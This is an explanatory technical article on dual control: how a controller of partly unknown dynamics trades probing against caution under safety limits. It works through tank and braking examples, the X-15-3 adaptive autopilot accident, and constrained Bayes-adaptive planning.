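# Dual control under safety constraints: probing changed dynamics or staying cautious

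## Learning a changed system while staying within limits

Dual control is the control of a system with partly unknown dynamics, in which each input both steers the system and affects what the controller can learn about it. The problem arises when conditions change during operation, for example when a robot arm picks up a load of unknown mass, a chemical reactor develops a fault, or rain falls on a road. The controller then has to learn how the system now behaves while operating it.

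Braking on a road whose grip has changed is a simple example of the difficulty. Dry asphalt lets a car lose roughly 8 metres per second of speed every second; packed snow allows perhaps 3. Braking gently, at 2, is safe on both surfaces, but the car slows in almost the same way on each, so the driver learns only that the grip is not extremely low. Braking at 6 would immediately show the driver which surface it is, because the car would slow as commanded on asphalt, while on snow the wheels would lock and the car would slide. A full stop from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) takes about 25 metres on asphalt and 67 on snow, so a driver who always allows for snow leaves about 40 metres more than necessary at every stop on a dry road.

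The same problem arises in automated vehicles. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) plan the motion of a racing car with unknown tyre-road friction and a four-rotor drone with unknown air drag. They observe that a vehicle on its normal course may not produce enough information to estimate these quantities, and that conservative assumptions can hurt performance even when they keep the vehicle safe.

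### Dynamics, context and constraints

The dynamics of a system are the rule that gives its next state from its present state, the input and chance disturbances. For the car, the state is its position, heading and speed, the inputs are braking and steering, and the disturbances are bumps and gusts. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write the rule as $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, with state $x$, input $u$, disturbance $w$ and time step $k$, in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that covers both control theory and reinforcement learning (methods by which an agent learns from reward). The context is the unknown, usually fixed, feature of the environment that sets this rule, which for the car is the road's grip. When the context changes, the old rule gives wrong predictions. On a road that has become slippery, for example, the same pressure on the brake pedal gives a longer stop. A driver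 may know that it has snowed without knowing how slippery the road has become.

A constraint is a limit that the system must respect, and a violation is any breach of it. Constraints can apply to states, such as staying in the lane, or to inputs, such as the brakes' maximum force. Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which must hold at every step, probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, which a controller only has an incentive to respect. They count a limit on the expected total of some cost over a whole run as a soft constraint.

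Such a ceiling is the defining feature of a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for each step and a limit $d$. The task is to find a policy $\pi$, a rule that selects an action in each state, which solves

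$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r(x_k,u_k)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c(x_k,u_k)\Big] \le d .$$

For the car, the reward $r$ might be the distance covered in each second, and the cost might be 1 for each second in which the car slides and 0 otherwise. With $d = 0.1$ per trip, the car may slide for a tenth of a second per trip on average. Because the limit applies to the average, it allows long slides if they are rare. A car that slides for ten seconds on one trip in a hundred, and never on the others, meets it exactly. Only a limit of zero rules out sliding, because the cost is never negative, so its average is zero only if slides have probability zero.

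The formula requires the probabilities of the next state to be known. On the changed road, those probabilities depend on the grip, so the same policy may satisfy the limit on asphalt and break it on snow. The driver cannot calculate in advance which will happen and has to drive to find out.

### Feldbaum's two roles of control

Alexander Feldbaum, a control engineer in Moscow, described the conflict between steering and learning in a series of papers in the Russian journal *Avtomatika i Telemekhanika*. *Dual control theory. I* (1960) compared the basic problems of communication theory and automatic control, introduced the idea of dual control, and formulated the problem of designing a statistically optimal closed-loop system (one that observes its own results). A radio receiver and a controller both have to infer something hidden from noisy signals, but only the controller influences, through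 its inputs, the signals it will later receive.

Two months later, in *Dual control theory. II* (1960), Feldbaum derived the general form of the optimal algorithm for open-loop and then closed-loop systems, and compared the two solutions. His *Theory of dual control* (1961) worked through two cases: keeping a linear system steady, judged by mean-square error, and automatically searching for the lowest output of a system whose response curve is a parabola. In *Dual control theory. IV* (1961), he extended the algorithm to systems with memory and with several inputs and outputs. He described dual control most plainly in the abstract of *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" and directive actions that bring the controlled system to the required state. Åström (2020), in his lecture *Adaptive Control*, reduces the idea to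 a rule that control should be directing as well as investigating.

The two roles conflict because the input that controls the system best is seldom the one that yields the most information about it. According to *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974), learning may improve later control, but excessive probing raises the expected cost even though it promotes learning. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) explicitly identifies this as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

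Feldbaum used dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman had published in book form in 1957. The method starts from the last decision, works out the best input for every situation that could arise at that point, and steps backwards one decision at a time. When the dynamics are unknown, the situation has to include what the controller knows, which here is the car's position and speed and the probability of each level of grip given the data so far. An input that sharpens those probabilities leads to a better situation at the next step, and the backward calculation counts this benefit, so no separate instruction to explore is needed. As Heirung, Paulson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, the optimal policy probes the system whenever probing is advantageous.

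This solves the problem only in principle. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of states, inputs and uncertain quantities, and Tse remarked that in practice "the problem only begins with these equations". Half a century later, *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (2025) still describes the exact solution as generally intractable, so engineers treat Feldbaum's solution as a standard to approximate.

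### Caution and probing

In *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, Jacobs and Patchell (1972) examined two simple problems with known solutions. They concluded that, outside a special class of linear problems with quadratic costs, a control law may need extra terms for the interaction between reducing uncertainty and exercising control. They described these terms as caution and probing, the words now used for the structure of an optimal dual controller. The ideas predate these names, since Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information in the Control of Uncertain Systems*, trace the need for caution to Feldbaum as well as to Jacobs and Patchell.

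Bar-Shalom and Tse published their paper in a journal of the National Bureau of Economic Research. Economists were interested in the question because they also advise on steering a system, the economy, whose parameters they know imperfectly. The paper splits the expected future cost of an input into a part that ignores uncertainty, a caution part and a probing part. The caution part covers uncertainty that the present input cannot remove but can magnify. For example, pressing hard on a brake of uncertain strength gives a wider spread of outcomes than pressing lightly. The probing part covers uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, and that a well-chosen input now can reduce. The controller picks the input with the smallest total cost.

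Most practical controllers neglect at least one of these parts. A certainty-equivalent controller neglects both and acts as if its current best estimate were exactly right. If it estimates that the road allows a deceleration of 6, it plans its stops at 6, whether the estimate rests on one measurement or on a thousand. Tse notes that certainty equivalence is exactly optimal for a linear system with known dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, where the inputs cannot influence the uncertainty. For unknown dynamics, *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a proof that the regret of a certainty-equivalent controller, its shortfall against a controller that knows the true system, grows at close to the lowest possible rate, provided that it keeps the system stable. It does so when the uncertainty is small enough, which may well not be the case after a sudden change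 of context.

A cautious controller acts less aggressively when the spread of its estimate is wide. On the changed road it might plan its stops at 4, or at 2. But weaker inputs are usually less informative, so the uncertainty persists and keeps the controller cautious. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says such a controller can "entirely prevent learning".

A controller of either kind can learn passively, updating its estimate from whatever data its normal operation happens to produce. Tse calls this learning "accidental". An actively probing controller chooses inputs partly or wholly for the information they will give. For example, it might press the brake firmly for a moment on an empty straight, well before the first bend. Heirung and colleagues stress that passive and probing controllers can process the data in the same way, typically by Bayes' rule,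 but that only the probing controller can make the data more informative.

Bar-Shalom and Tse compared several of these strategies on a system with one unknown parameter, the gain, which determines how strongly and in which direction the input moves the state. The controller chose two inputs in sequence, and they averaged the cost over 10,000 simulated runs for each choice of the first. In one case the gain was as likely to be positive as negative, so the best estimate of it was zero. The certainty-equivalent controller treats this estimate as exact, so it applied no input, and a cautious controller did the same. With a first input of zero, neither could learn anything about the gain, so the second input was also zero and the average cost was 24.10. The method with a probing term used a first input of 2.40, which reduced the cost to 18.70. The best first input, found by search, was 1.67,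 with a cost of 17.60.

In their six other cases caution mattered more than probing. In one, the best first input was 1.63, compared with 2.53 for the certainty-equivalent controller, and a purely cautious controller came within 0.1% of the lowest cost. Ordinary operation moved these systems enough for the controller to learn without deliberate probing. A problem with two decisions also leaves almost no time to use what a probe reveals, and Bar-Shalom and Tse themselves asked for comparisons over longer horizons. The case for probing is stronger after an abrupt change. In simulations of a chemical reactor and a bioreactor, Heirung and colleagues found active learning particularly beneficial when a fault or other sudden event had made the old model wrong.

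### Lost reward and violations

Heirung and colleagues point out that Feldbaum posed the dual control problem for systems without constraints. As late as 2026, Naveed and colleagues wrote that dual control approaches do not in general consider safety constraints. This omission matters because violating a safety constraint is a different kind of loss from poor control.

Feldbaum's problem adds all losses into one sum, so a heavy early loss is acceptable if the later gains are larger. A car that brakes clumsily for ten minutes while it learns the road loses some time, but it can make up that time by driving better for the rest of the day. A car that slides into a barrier cannot go on to use what it has learnt. Other violations leave the system intact, but an authority still forbids them. A reactor may survive a brief excursion above its permitted temperature, for example, but its operator may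 not allow the excursion in order to improve the model. Violations that do little harm in small numbers, such as short slides that wear the tyres, fit the constrained Markov decision process with a limit above zero. The controller may then use violations up to that limit to learn, but it may not exceed the limit for any reward.

Feldbaum's formulation can include a very large penalty for a crash, but a large enough gain from learning will outweigh any finite penalty. If the dynamics are known, a designer can usually tune the penalty until the best policy stays within the limit, but the right value depends on the dynamics. A penalty that keeps slides rare on asphalt may be too small on snow, where keeping up speed means sliding far more often, and the driver does not know how much grip the road has.

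Constraints make learning more dangerous, but they also raise the value of information. If a car must never run into the vehicle ahead, a poor estimate of the grip forces it to keep 67 metres clear where 25 would do. Without that rule, the same estimate would only make its braking somewhat imprecise. Naveed and colleagues respond with a planner that allows an exploratory manoeuvre only after checking separately that it is safe and that the performance it sacrifices stays within a fixed limit.

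Learning slowly can also be unsafe. In November 1967 an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, crashed while using an adaptive autopilot, which adjusted its own gain (how strongly it responds to an error) in flight. Åström attributes the crash to logic that did not increase the gain fast enough.

Feldbaum's theory leaves several questions open for a constrained learner. How much does an input of a given strength reveal, and how much of the safety margin does it use? What would the best plan be with unlimited computing time and a limit on violations that applied during learning as well as after it? Starting with worst-case limits and relaxing them as ordinary data arrive may be enough. Otherwise, the controller has to test the system on purpose and needs a way to check beforehand that the test is safe. On some roads, no safe input can distinguish snow from asphalt. The driver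 must then decide whether to keep allowing an extra 40 metres per stop for snow on a road that may be dry.

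## How test inputs reveal the dynamics and use up safety margin

It is easiest to calculate what a test input reveals, and what it risks, for a system with a single unknown number. Consider a tank whose level a pump must hold at a target. Let $y(t)$ be the deviation from the target at step $t$, $u(t)$ the pump setting, and $e(t)$ a random disturbance, such as a change in the inflow, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

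$$y(t+1) = y(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t).$$

Control engineers call this system an integrator because the level accumulates everything that flows in. The context is the gain $b$, the change in level that one unit of pump setting produces. It is negative if the pump is connected backwards.

### Learning from a linear measurement

The controller observes the level before and after each input, so it can calculate the change, $z = y(t+1) - y(t) = bu + e$. This measurement is linear in the unknown gain $b$ because $u$ is known. Dividing by $u$ gives an estimate of the gain, $z/u = b + e/u$, whose error has variance $\sigma^2/u^2$. Doubling the input therefore cuts this variance to a quarter. With no input, the level changes only through the disturbance, so the measurement gives no information about $b$.

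The controller usually starts with some belief about the gain, which a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\hat b$ and variance $P$ can describe. If the disturbances are also Gaussian and independent of each other, Bayes' rule adds up the precisions, which are the reciprocals of the variances:

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{\sum u^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The precision of the estimate grows with the sum of the squared inputs. Sixteen inputs of size 0.5 therefore provide as much information as one input of size 2, and pumping in is as informative as pumping out the same amount.

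Suppose the gain estimate is 0.5 with variance 0.75, the noise variance is 1, and the level is 1 above its target. The controller applies an input of −2, and the deviation falls to 0.4. Dividing the change of −0.6 by the input gives a measured gain of 0.3. This measurement has precision 4, compared with 1.33 for the earlier estimate, so the new estimate is the precision-weighted average of 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.35. Its variance is 1/5.33, or about 0.19.

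Many complicated machines lead to the same calculation. Naveed and colleagues write the equations of motion of their vehicles as

$$z(t) = \Phi(x(t),u(t))\,\theta + w(t),$$

where $\theta$ lists the unknown parameters, $w$ is a disturbance and $z$ is the part of the motion that the known dynamics leave unexplained. The matrix $\Phi$, called the regressor, can depend on the state and input in any known way, as long as the parameters themselves only multiply it. For a drone with an unknown drag coefficient, the regressor grows with airspeed, so the drone learns more about its drag by flying fast. Because $z$ contains an acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly, Naveed and colleagues add up both sides of the equation over a short time window. The calculation then needs only the measured states and inputs.

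The braking example is less favourable because gentle stops never reach the limit of grip. A hundred gentle stops teach the driver little more about that limit than one does, so the driver has to come close to the limit to find it.

### Learning when only a bound on the noise is known

The formula for precision requires a probability distribution for the noise, but engineers often know only a bound, for example that gusts never exceed a certain strength. Set-membership identification needs only the bound. It starts with an uncertainty set that contains the true parameter and, after every measurement, removes each value that fits the data only if the noise exceeded the bound.

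Suppose that the disturbance in the tank never exceeds 1 in either direction and that the gain lies between −1 and 2. The true gain is 0.5, the level starts at 1, and the disturbance in the next step happens to be 0.4. After an input of −2, the level is 0.4, a change of −0.6. The pump must then have contributed between −1.6 and 0.4, so the gain lies between −0.2 and 0.8. This one test shrinks the interval's width from 3 to 1. With an input of −0.5 and the same disturbance, the level would instead be 1.15. The gain could then be anywhere from −2.3 to 1.7, so the test would rule out only the values above 1.7.

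A single test narrows the gain to an interval of width $2\bar w/|u|$, where $\bar w$ is the noise bound, so stronger inputs help here too. Repeating a test helps only when the noise comes close to its bound. If the noise is uniformly distributed between its limits, the average width after $n$ tests is $4\bar w/((n+1)|u|)$, so nineteen inputs of size 2 would narrow the interval in the example to about 0.1 on average. If the noise is usually much smaller than the bound, the interval may hardly shrink.

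With several unknown parameters, each measurement cuts the set of possible values along flat faces. Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020), in *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, use this method for linear systems with bounded disturbances. The exact set would gain faces with every measurement, so they fix the number and directions of the faces in advance and only move them inwards, which takes a few small linear optimisation problems at each step. The resulting set can be larger than the exact one, but it never excludes a value the data still allow. Naveed and colleagues use a box, with lower and upper bounds for each parameter, and take its midpoint as the estimate for planning.

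If the noise bound is correct and the parameter stays constant, the set always contains the true parameter, so a plan that is safe for every member of the set is safe for the real system. A single disturbance larger than the bound can lead the procedure to remove the true value. The parameter must stay constant because each new set lies inside the previous one. If the road freezes again after the car has ruled out ice, the set cannot widen to include the new value.

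### Why a well-regulated system stops revealing its dynamics

When several parameters are unknown, the inputs have to be varied as well as strong. Consider a system with two unknowns, $x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t)$. Under the feedback rule $u = -k\,x$, it becomes $x(t+1) = (a - bk)\,x(t) + e(t)$. The data therefore determine only $a - bk$, however long the system runs. With $k = 0.5$, a system with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, because each halves its deviation at every step. If an operator lowers $k$ to 0.2 to save energy, the first system still settles, keeping 0.8 of its deviation per step, but the second multiplies its deviation by 1.4 per step and diverges.

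Excitation conditions state when data are rich enough to rule out such cases. Naveed and colleagues set out two. Both use $\mathcal F$, the regressor added up over a short window. Finite excitation requires a stored collection of measurements to satisfy

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\sum_j \mathcal F_j^{\top}\mathcal F_j\Big) \ge \lambda_{\text{FE}} > 0 .$$

The matrix in brackets generalizes the sum of squared inputs to several parameters. Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ measures the information about the combination of parameters that the data determine worst. In the feedback example, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero because the input is always the same multiple of the state. Using a second value of $k$ or adding a small test signal to the feedback would make it positive.

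Persistent excitation is more demanding. It requires

$$\int_t^{t+T} \mathcal F(\tau)^{\top}\mathcal F(\tau)\,d\tau \ \ge\ c\,I \quad \text{for all } t,$$

with fixed positive numbers $T$ and $c$ and the identity matrix $I$. Every stretch of length $T$ must contain at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of parameters, for as long as the system runs. Finite excitation is enough to identify a parameter that never changes. A controller that has to notice later changes needs fresh data, and persistent excitation guarantees them.

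Good control makes both conditions harder to meet. As the controller brings the system to its target, the deviations and inputs shrink, and so does the regressor. A car at a steady speed on a straight road, for example, produces almost no information about its tyres. Disturbances keep the system moving a little and the controller reacts to them, but under a fixed feedback rule the data still cannot separate the effect of the input from the effect of the state.

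Parsi and colleagues discuss an earlier remedy, which constrains the input so that the controller keeps exciting the system. This guarantees that the estimates converge to the true parameters, but it can cause far too much probing once the uncertainty is small. They also object to rewarding a controller just for reducing the variance of its estimates, since a more precise estimate does not always improve control. In the tank, precise knowledge of the gain is valuable because every correction depends on it, but a parameter that hardly affects the input is not worth a risky test.

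### What a test costs in safety margin

Suppose now that the tank overflows or runs dry if the deviation exceeds 3 in either direction. The level is 1, the gain estimate is 0.5 with variance 0.75, and the noise variance is 1, as before. After an input $u$, the next level has mean $y + \hat b u$ and variance $\sigma^2 + Pu^2$, where the term $Pu^2$ comes from the uncertainty about the gain. The variance of the level and the variance that will remain in the gain estimate depend on the same factor:

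$$R = 1 + \frac{P u^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[y(t+1)] = \sigma^2 R, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = \frac{P}{R}.$$

An input that halves the variance of the gain estimate doubles the variance of the next level, because a test can distinguish two gains only if they would lead to different levels. A wider range of possible levels extends closer to the safety limits.

A certainty-equivalent controller chooses the input that would bring the level exactly to its target if the estimate were right, $u = -y/\hat b = -2$. A cautious controller minimises the expected square of the next deviation, which is $(y + \hat b u)^2 + P u^2 + \sigma^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

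$$u = -\frac{\hat b\, y}{\hat b^2 + P} = -\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.25 + 0.75} = -0.5 .$$

Bar-Shalom and Tse use a formula of this kind for the last decision in their two-step problem, with an extra term in the denominator for the penalty on the input. Caution is optimal there because no later decision could use what a test reveals.

The probability of a violation follows from the normal distribution. After an input of −2 the expected level is 0 and its standard deviation is 2, so each limit is 1.5 standard deviations away, and the two tails of 6.7% add up to about 13%. After an input of −0.5 the expected level is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 1.09. The upper limit is then 2.06 standard deviations away, which gives a probability of about 2%, and the lower limit adds almost nothing. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

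| Input | Expected next level | Variance of next level | Probability of violation | Remaining variance of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 0.75 |
| −0.5 (cautious) | 0.75 | 1.19 | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| −2 (certainty-equivalent) | 0.00 | 4.00 | 13.4% | 0.19 |
| +2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 31.5% | 0.19 |

A zero input yields no information and is slightly riskier than the cautious input, because it leaves the level closer to the upper limit. A small correction therefore improves safety and yields a little information. The risk rises steeply for larger inputs. If the operator accepts a violation probability of 5%, the controller can apply an input of −1, which removes over 40% of the variance, but it cannot apply −2.

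The inputs −2 and +2 are equally informative, but +2 pushes the level towards the nearer limit and more than doubles the risk. The direction and timing of a test therefore affect its risk but not how much the controller learns from it.

The certainty-equivalent controller would also underestimate the risk of a violation. If the gain were exactly 0.5, an input of −2 would give the level a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of a violation would be 0.27%. The true probability is fifty times higher because the belief also includes gains that are near zero, negative or well above 1.

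The information from the strong input reduces later risk. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.5 and the level is 1 again later. A cautious controller would then have a 1.2% chance of a violation in its next correction if the variance were 0.19, compared with 1.9% if it were 0.63. Making up for the extra 11 percentage points of risk from the strong input would take about sixteen such corrections. In practice it would take more, because the controller that started cautiously would keep learning.

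### The turn-off phenomenon

A cautious controller can become trapped in uncertainty. A high variance $P$ in the denominator of its input formula makes the input small, and a small input adds little to the sum of squares, so $P$ stays high. The name for this trap, the turn-off phenomenon, goes back at least to *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971), a research report from the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden. Flídr and Šimandl, control engineers at the University of West Bohemia, list it as a weakness of the cautious controller, which is otherwise fairly easy to design and takes proper account of uncertainty.

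In the tank, the trap occurs when the estimated gain happens to fall close to zero. With an estimate of 0.05 and a variance of 0.75, the cautious input at a level of 1 is −0.05/0.7525, or about −0.07. That input reduces the variance only from 0.75 to 0.748. If the true gain is 0.5, it corrects only about 3% of the deviation, so the level drifts almost as if the pump were off.

If the gain changes over time, uncertainty about it can grow faster than the test inputs reduce it. Suppose that wear in the pump adds 0.01 to the variance of the gain at every step. The test in the previous paragraph removes only about 0.0025, so the variance rises to about 0.758 and the next input at the same level is slightly weaker.

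The cautious input is proportional to the level's deviation from the target, so learning resumes only when the deviation is large enough to produce a strong input. With the numbers above, the input would reach a size of 0.5 at a deviation of about 7.5, far beyond the limit of 3. Without control, a tank starting from a level of 1 crosses the limit after about twelve steps on average. Caution can therefore cause a violation, because the controller stops correcting the level.

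A controller that plans several steps ahead can avoid the trap by testing the pump while the level is near its target. Suppose the level is 0, the estimate is 0 and its variance is 0.75. A controller that considers only the next step applies no input, and the expected sum of the squared deviations over the next two steps is 3. A test input of 0.3 raises the first expected square by about 0.07 and lowers the second by about 0.10, because the controller can use what it has learnt. The total falls to 2.97. An input of 1 would raise the total to about 3.45, because the test would add more to the first expected square than the knowledge could remove from the second. With more steps left, the same knowledge would help at more than one later step.

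Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the dual control law for the integrator with a constant gain by solving the Bellman equation, the backward calculation that Feldbaum had used. They reviewed the numerical difficulties, which arise even with a single unknown parameter, and introduced a way of displaying the solution that makes it easy to compare with the certainty-equivalent and cautious laws. In suitable units, all three laws depend on the same two numbers: the deviation relative to the noise, $\eta = y/\sigma$, and the estimate relative to its uncertainty, $\beta = \hat b/\sqrt P$. If $\mu = u\sqrt P/\sigma$ denotes the input in the same units, the certainty-equivalent law is $\mu = -\eta/\beta$ and the cautious law is $\mu = -\beta\eta/(1+\beta^2)$. When the estimate is precise, $\beta$ is large and the two almost agree. The choice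 between them matters most when the estimate is small relative to its uncertainty, because as $\beta$ approaches zero the certainty-equivalent input becomes very large while the cautious input vanishes.

Cervin (1998), in *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, treated the harder case of a gain that varies over time. He approximated the dual controller with a small neural network, and this approximation performed much better than the certainty-equivalent and cautious controllers.

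### The oscillation in the X-15-3

The X-15-3, which crashed in 1967, had a controller that learnt by keeping the aircraft close to instability. At the top of a flight the air was so thin that the tail surfaces had almost no effect. Their effect increased rapidly during the descent, so the controller's gain, the strength of its response to an error, had to fall. The other two X-15s used gains that did not adapt in flight.

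According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, a point called the critical gain. It then monitored this small sustained oscillation, known as a limit cycle, and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed the mechanism as a filter that picks out the frequencies at which instability would appear, followed by a comparison of the signal's strength with a threshold. The gain fell when the signal was above the threshold and rose when it was below.

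The critical gain is an upper limit, and the system located it by staying close to it. Designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and over 65 flights the system handled better than the fixed-gain versions outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. But the method depended on a single signal, which other events could imitate or hide.

NASA found that pilot commands, electrical noise and turbulence often drove the gain below its critical value. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the system so much that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that turned the aircraft in thin air. Too high a gain was more dangerous. Slack in the control linkage kept small movements from reaching the tail surfaces, so no oscillation appeared and the gain drifted above its critical value. The controls then shook when a larger movement took up the slack. Engineers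 largely cured the shaking before the flights by limiting actuator speed and making the gain fall faster. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. On two flights this contributed to a brief loss of roll control.

The loss of the X-15-3 on 15 November 1967 was the only fatal flight accident of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). The accident began about a minute after launch, when the motor of a scientific probe started arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes, according to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr). The aircraft drifted off its heading, and the pilot, Michael Adams, reported a spin. *The X-15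 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, and attributes it to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

After three turns the aircraft left the spin and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system went into a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started.

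NASA's 1971 report and Barshi and colleagues both place the limit cycle after the spin and agree that it contributed to the destruction of the aircraft, but they differ on how. According to NASA, saturation removed the damping and effective control, so the motions left over from the spin persisted until the acceleration forces exceeded the strength of the structure. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to structural loads produced by the oscillating surfaces. Neither account matches Åström's explanation, in which the gain rose too slowly. NASA connects this kind of instability with a gain above the critical value, and Barshi and colleagues connect it with a gain at or near its maximum.

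Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident, assuming that the electrical disturbance had removed 80% of the effectiveness of one tail surface. Their model reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the limit cycle, but not the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin. Because the 80% figure is an assumption, the simulation shows that such a fault could lead to a similar crash but does not establish that one caused this crash.

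The accident is therefore weak evidence against probing in general, because an electrical fault started it and the pilot had already lost control once before the oscillation appeared. It is better evidence of a problem with the signal the system relied on. When that signal was quiet, the gain could be safely low, or slack or saturation could be hiding the instability, and the system raised the gain in either case. Adams could have switched the adaptive system off when he took manual control of the rockets, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that this would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

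## Optimal planning when the dynamics are unknown and violations are limited

A controller that plans many steps ahead can weigh the risk of a test against the later benefits of its result. To do this, it must include the current information about the dynamics in the state, as Feldbaum did. A limit on violations adds one more quantity to the state, the amount of violation still allowed.

### Adding the belief to the state

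Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, a doctoral thesis, treated the version without a limit, for Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities the agent does not know. The agent starts with a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each context $\theta$ that it might face. When it applies input $u$ in state $x$ and observes the next state $x'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,P_\theta(x'\mid x,u)}{\sum_{\vartheta} b(\vartheta)\,P_\vartheta(x'\mid x,u)} .$$

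Suppose a car has a 0.9 probability of good grip and makes a turn that always succeeds with good grip and succeeds half the time with poor grip. If the turn succeeds, the probability of good grip rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

The pair $(x,b)$, which Duff calls a hyperstate, contains everything from the past that matters for later decisions. The problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process again, with a larger state and known transition probabilities. With $n$ steps left, its Bellman equation is

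$$V_n(x,b)=\max_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V_{n-1}(x',b')\,\big],\qquad V_0=0,$$

where the expectation covers both the unknown context, weighted by $b$, and chance. This is the Bayes-adaptive problem. Its solution earns the highest total reward on average over the contexts in the prior, the belief at the start. An agent that always faces the same context may do worse than a controller designed for that context alone.

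As in Feldbaum's calculation, the term for later rewards, $V_{n-1}(x',b')$, already includes the value of a test, so the equation needs no bonus for information.

For example, a car drives ten rounds on a road that has good grip with probability 0.9. Driving slowly earns 1 per round and does not reveal the grip. Driving fast earns 2 per round on good grip, but on poor grip it earns 0 and causes a slide, which counts as one violation. The car can also use a round to probe the grip by braking hard for a moment. The probe earns 0 and reveals the grip, but on poor grip it causes a slide with probability 0.2. Once the car knows the grip, it drives fast if the grip is good and slowly if it is poor.

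| First round | Total reward, good grip | Total reward, poor grip | Average reward | Average violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, and slow in every later round | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Probe | 18 | 9 | 17.1 | 0.02 |
| Fast | 20 | 9 | 18.9 | 0.1 |

Compared with slow driving, the probe gives up a reward of 1 in the first round but raises the average total over the next nine rounds from 9 to 17.1. With only two rounds, the probe would earn 1.9 on average and slow driving 2, so slow driving would be optimal under the same equation.

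If violations do not count, the best plan is to drive fast immediately. A fast round reveals the grip as well as the probe does, and it earns money on the 90% of roads where the grip is good. The probe is useful only when the number of slides matters, because it gives the same information with a fifth of the risk.

### Adding the remaining budget

When the expected total of the cost $c$ must stay within the limit $d$, the agent also has to know how much of the limit it can still use. Subtracting each violation as it happens works if the limit is a count, such as two slides per day, but not if it is 0.05 expected slides, because a single slide would leave a budget of −0.95.

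The solution is to divide an expected budget among the possible outcomes before they occur. For each action and each observation that might follow, the plan fixes a budget $d'$ for the remaining steps:

$$V_n(x,b,d)=\max_{\pi,\,d'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r+V_{n-1}(x',b',d')\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\,c+d'\,\big]\le d .$$

The policy $\pi$ may choose its action at random. The state now consists of the physical state, the belief and the budget. After an outcome that receives no budget, the policy must follow a plan that cannot cause a violation.

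Always driving fast first causes 0.1 expected slides, averaged over the belief, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. Always probing first causes 0.02 and leaves part of the limit unused. The best plan chooses at random between the two, driving fast first with probability 0.375 and probing with probability 0.625. It causes 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.625 × 0.02 = 0.05 expected slides, and its average reward is 17.8. The first round uses up the limit, so later rounds must carry no risk, and they carry none because the grip is known by then.

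Randomising earns 0.7 more than always probing. The best policies in constrained problems are often randomised, because the limit on violations usually falls between what two fixed plans would use.

### Which limit to impose

The limit of 0.05 expected slides is an average over all roads. Slides happen only on roads with poor grip, which are one in ten, so the limit allows 0.5 expected slides on those roads.

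A stricter rule applies the limit of 0.05 separately in each context. On poor grip the probe causes 0.2 slides, so the car may probe only a quarter of the time and must otherwise drive slowly throughout. It then earns 0.25 × 17.1 + 0.75 × 10, or about 11.8, which is about 6 less than the 17.8 it could earn under the average limit.

Whether to limit violations on average or in every context depends partly on how reliable the prior is. If poor grip actually occurs on 30% of roads, the plan for the average limit causes 0.15 slides per trip, three times its limit. The plan for the per-context limit still meets it, because the prior affects only how that plan trades reward between contexts. The choice also depends on who suffers the violations. An average limit is reasonable for tyre wear, which a fleet owner pays for across all roads. It is harder to defend if people on icy roads bear all the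 risk and drivers elsewhere benefit.

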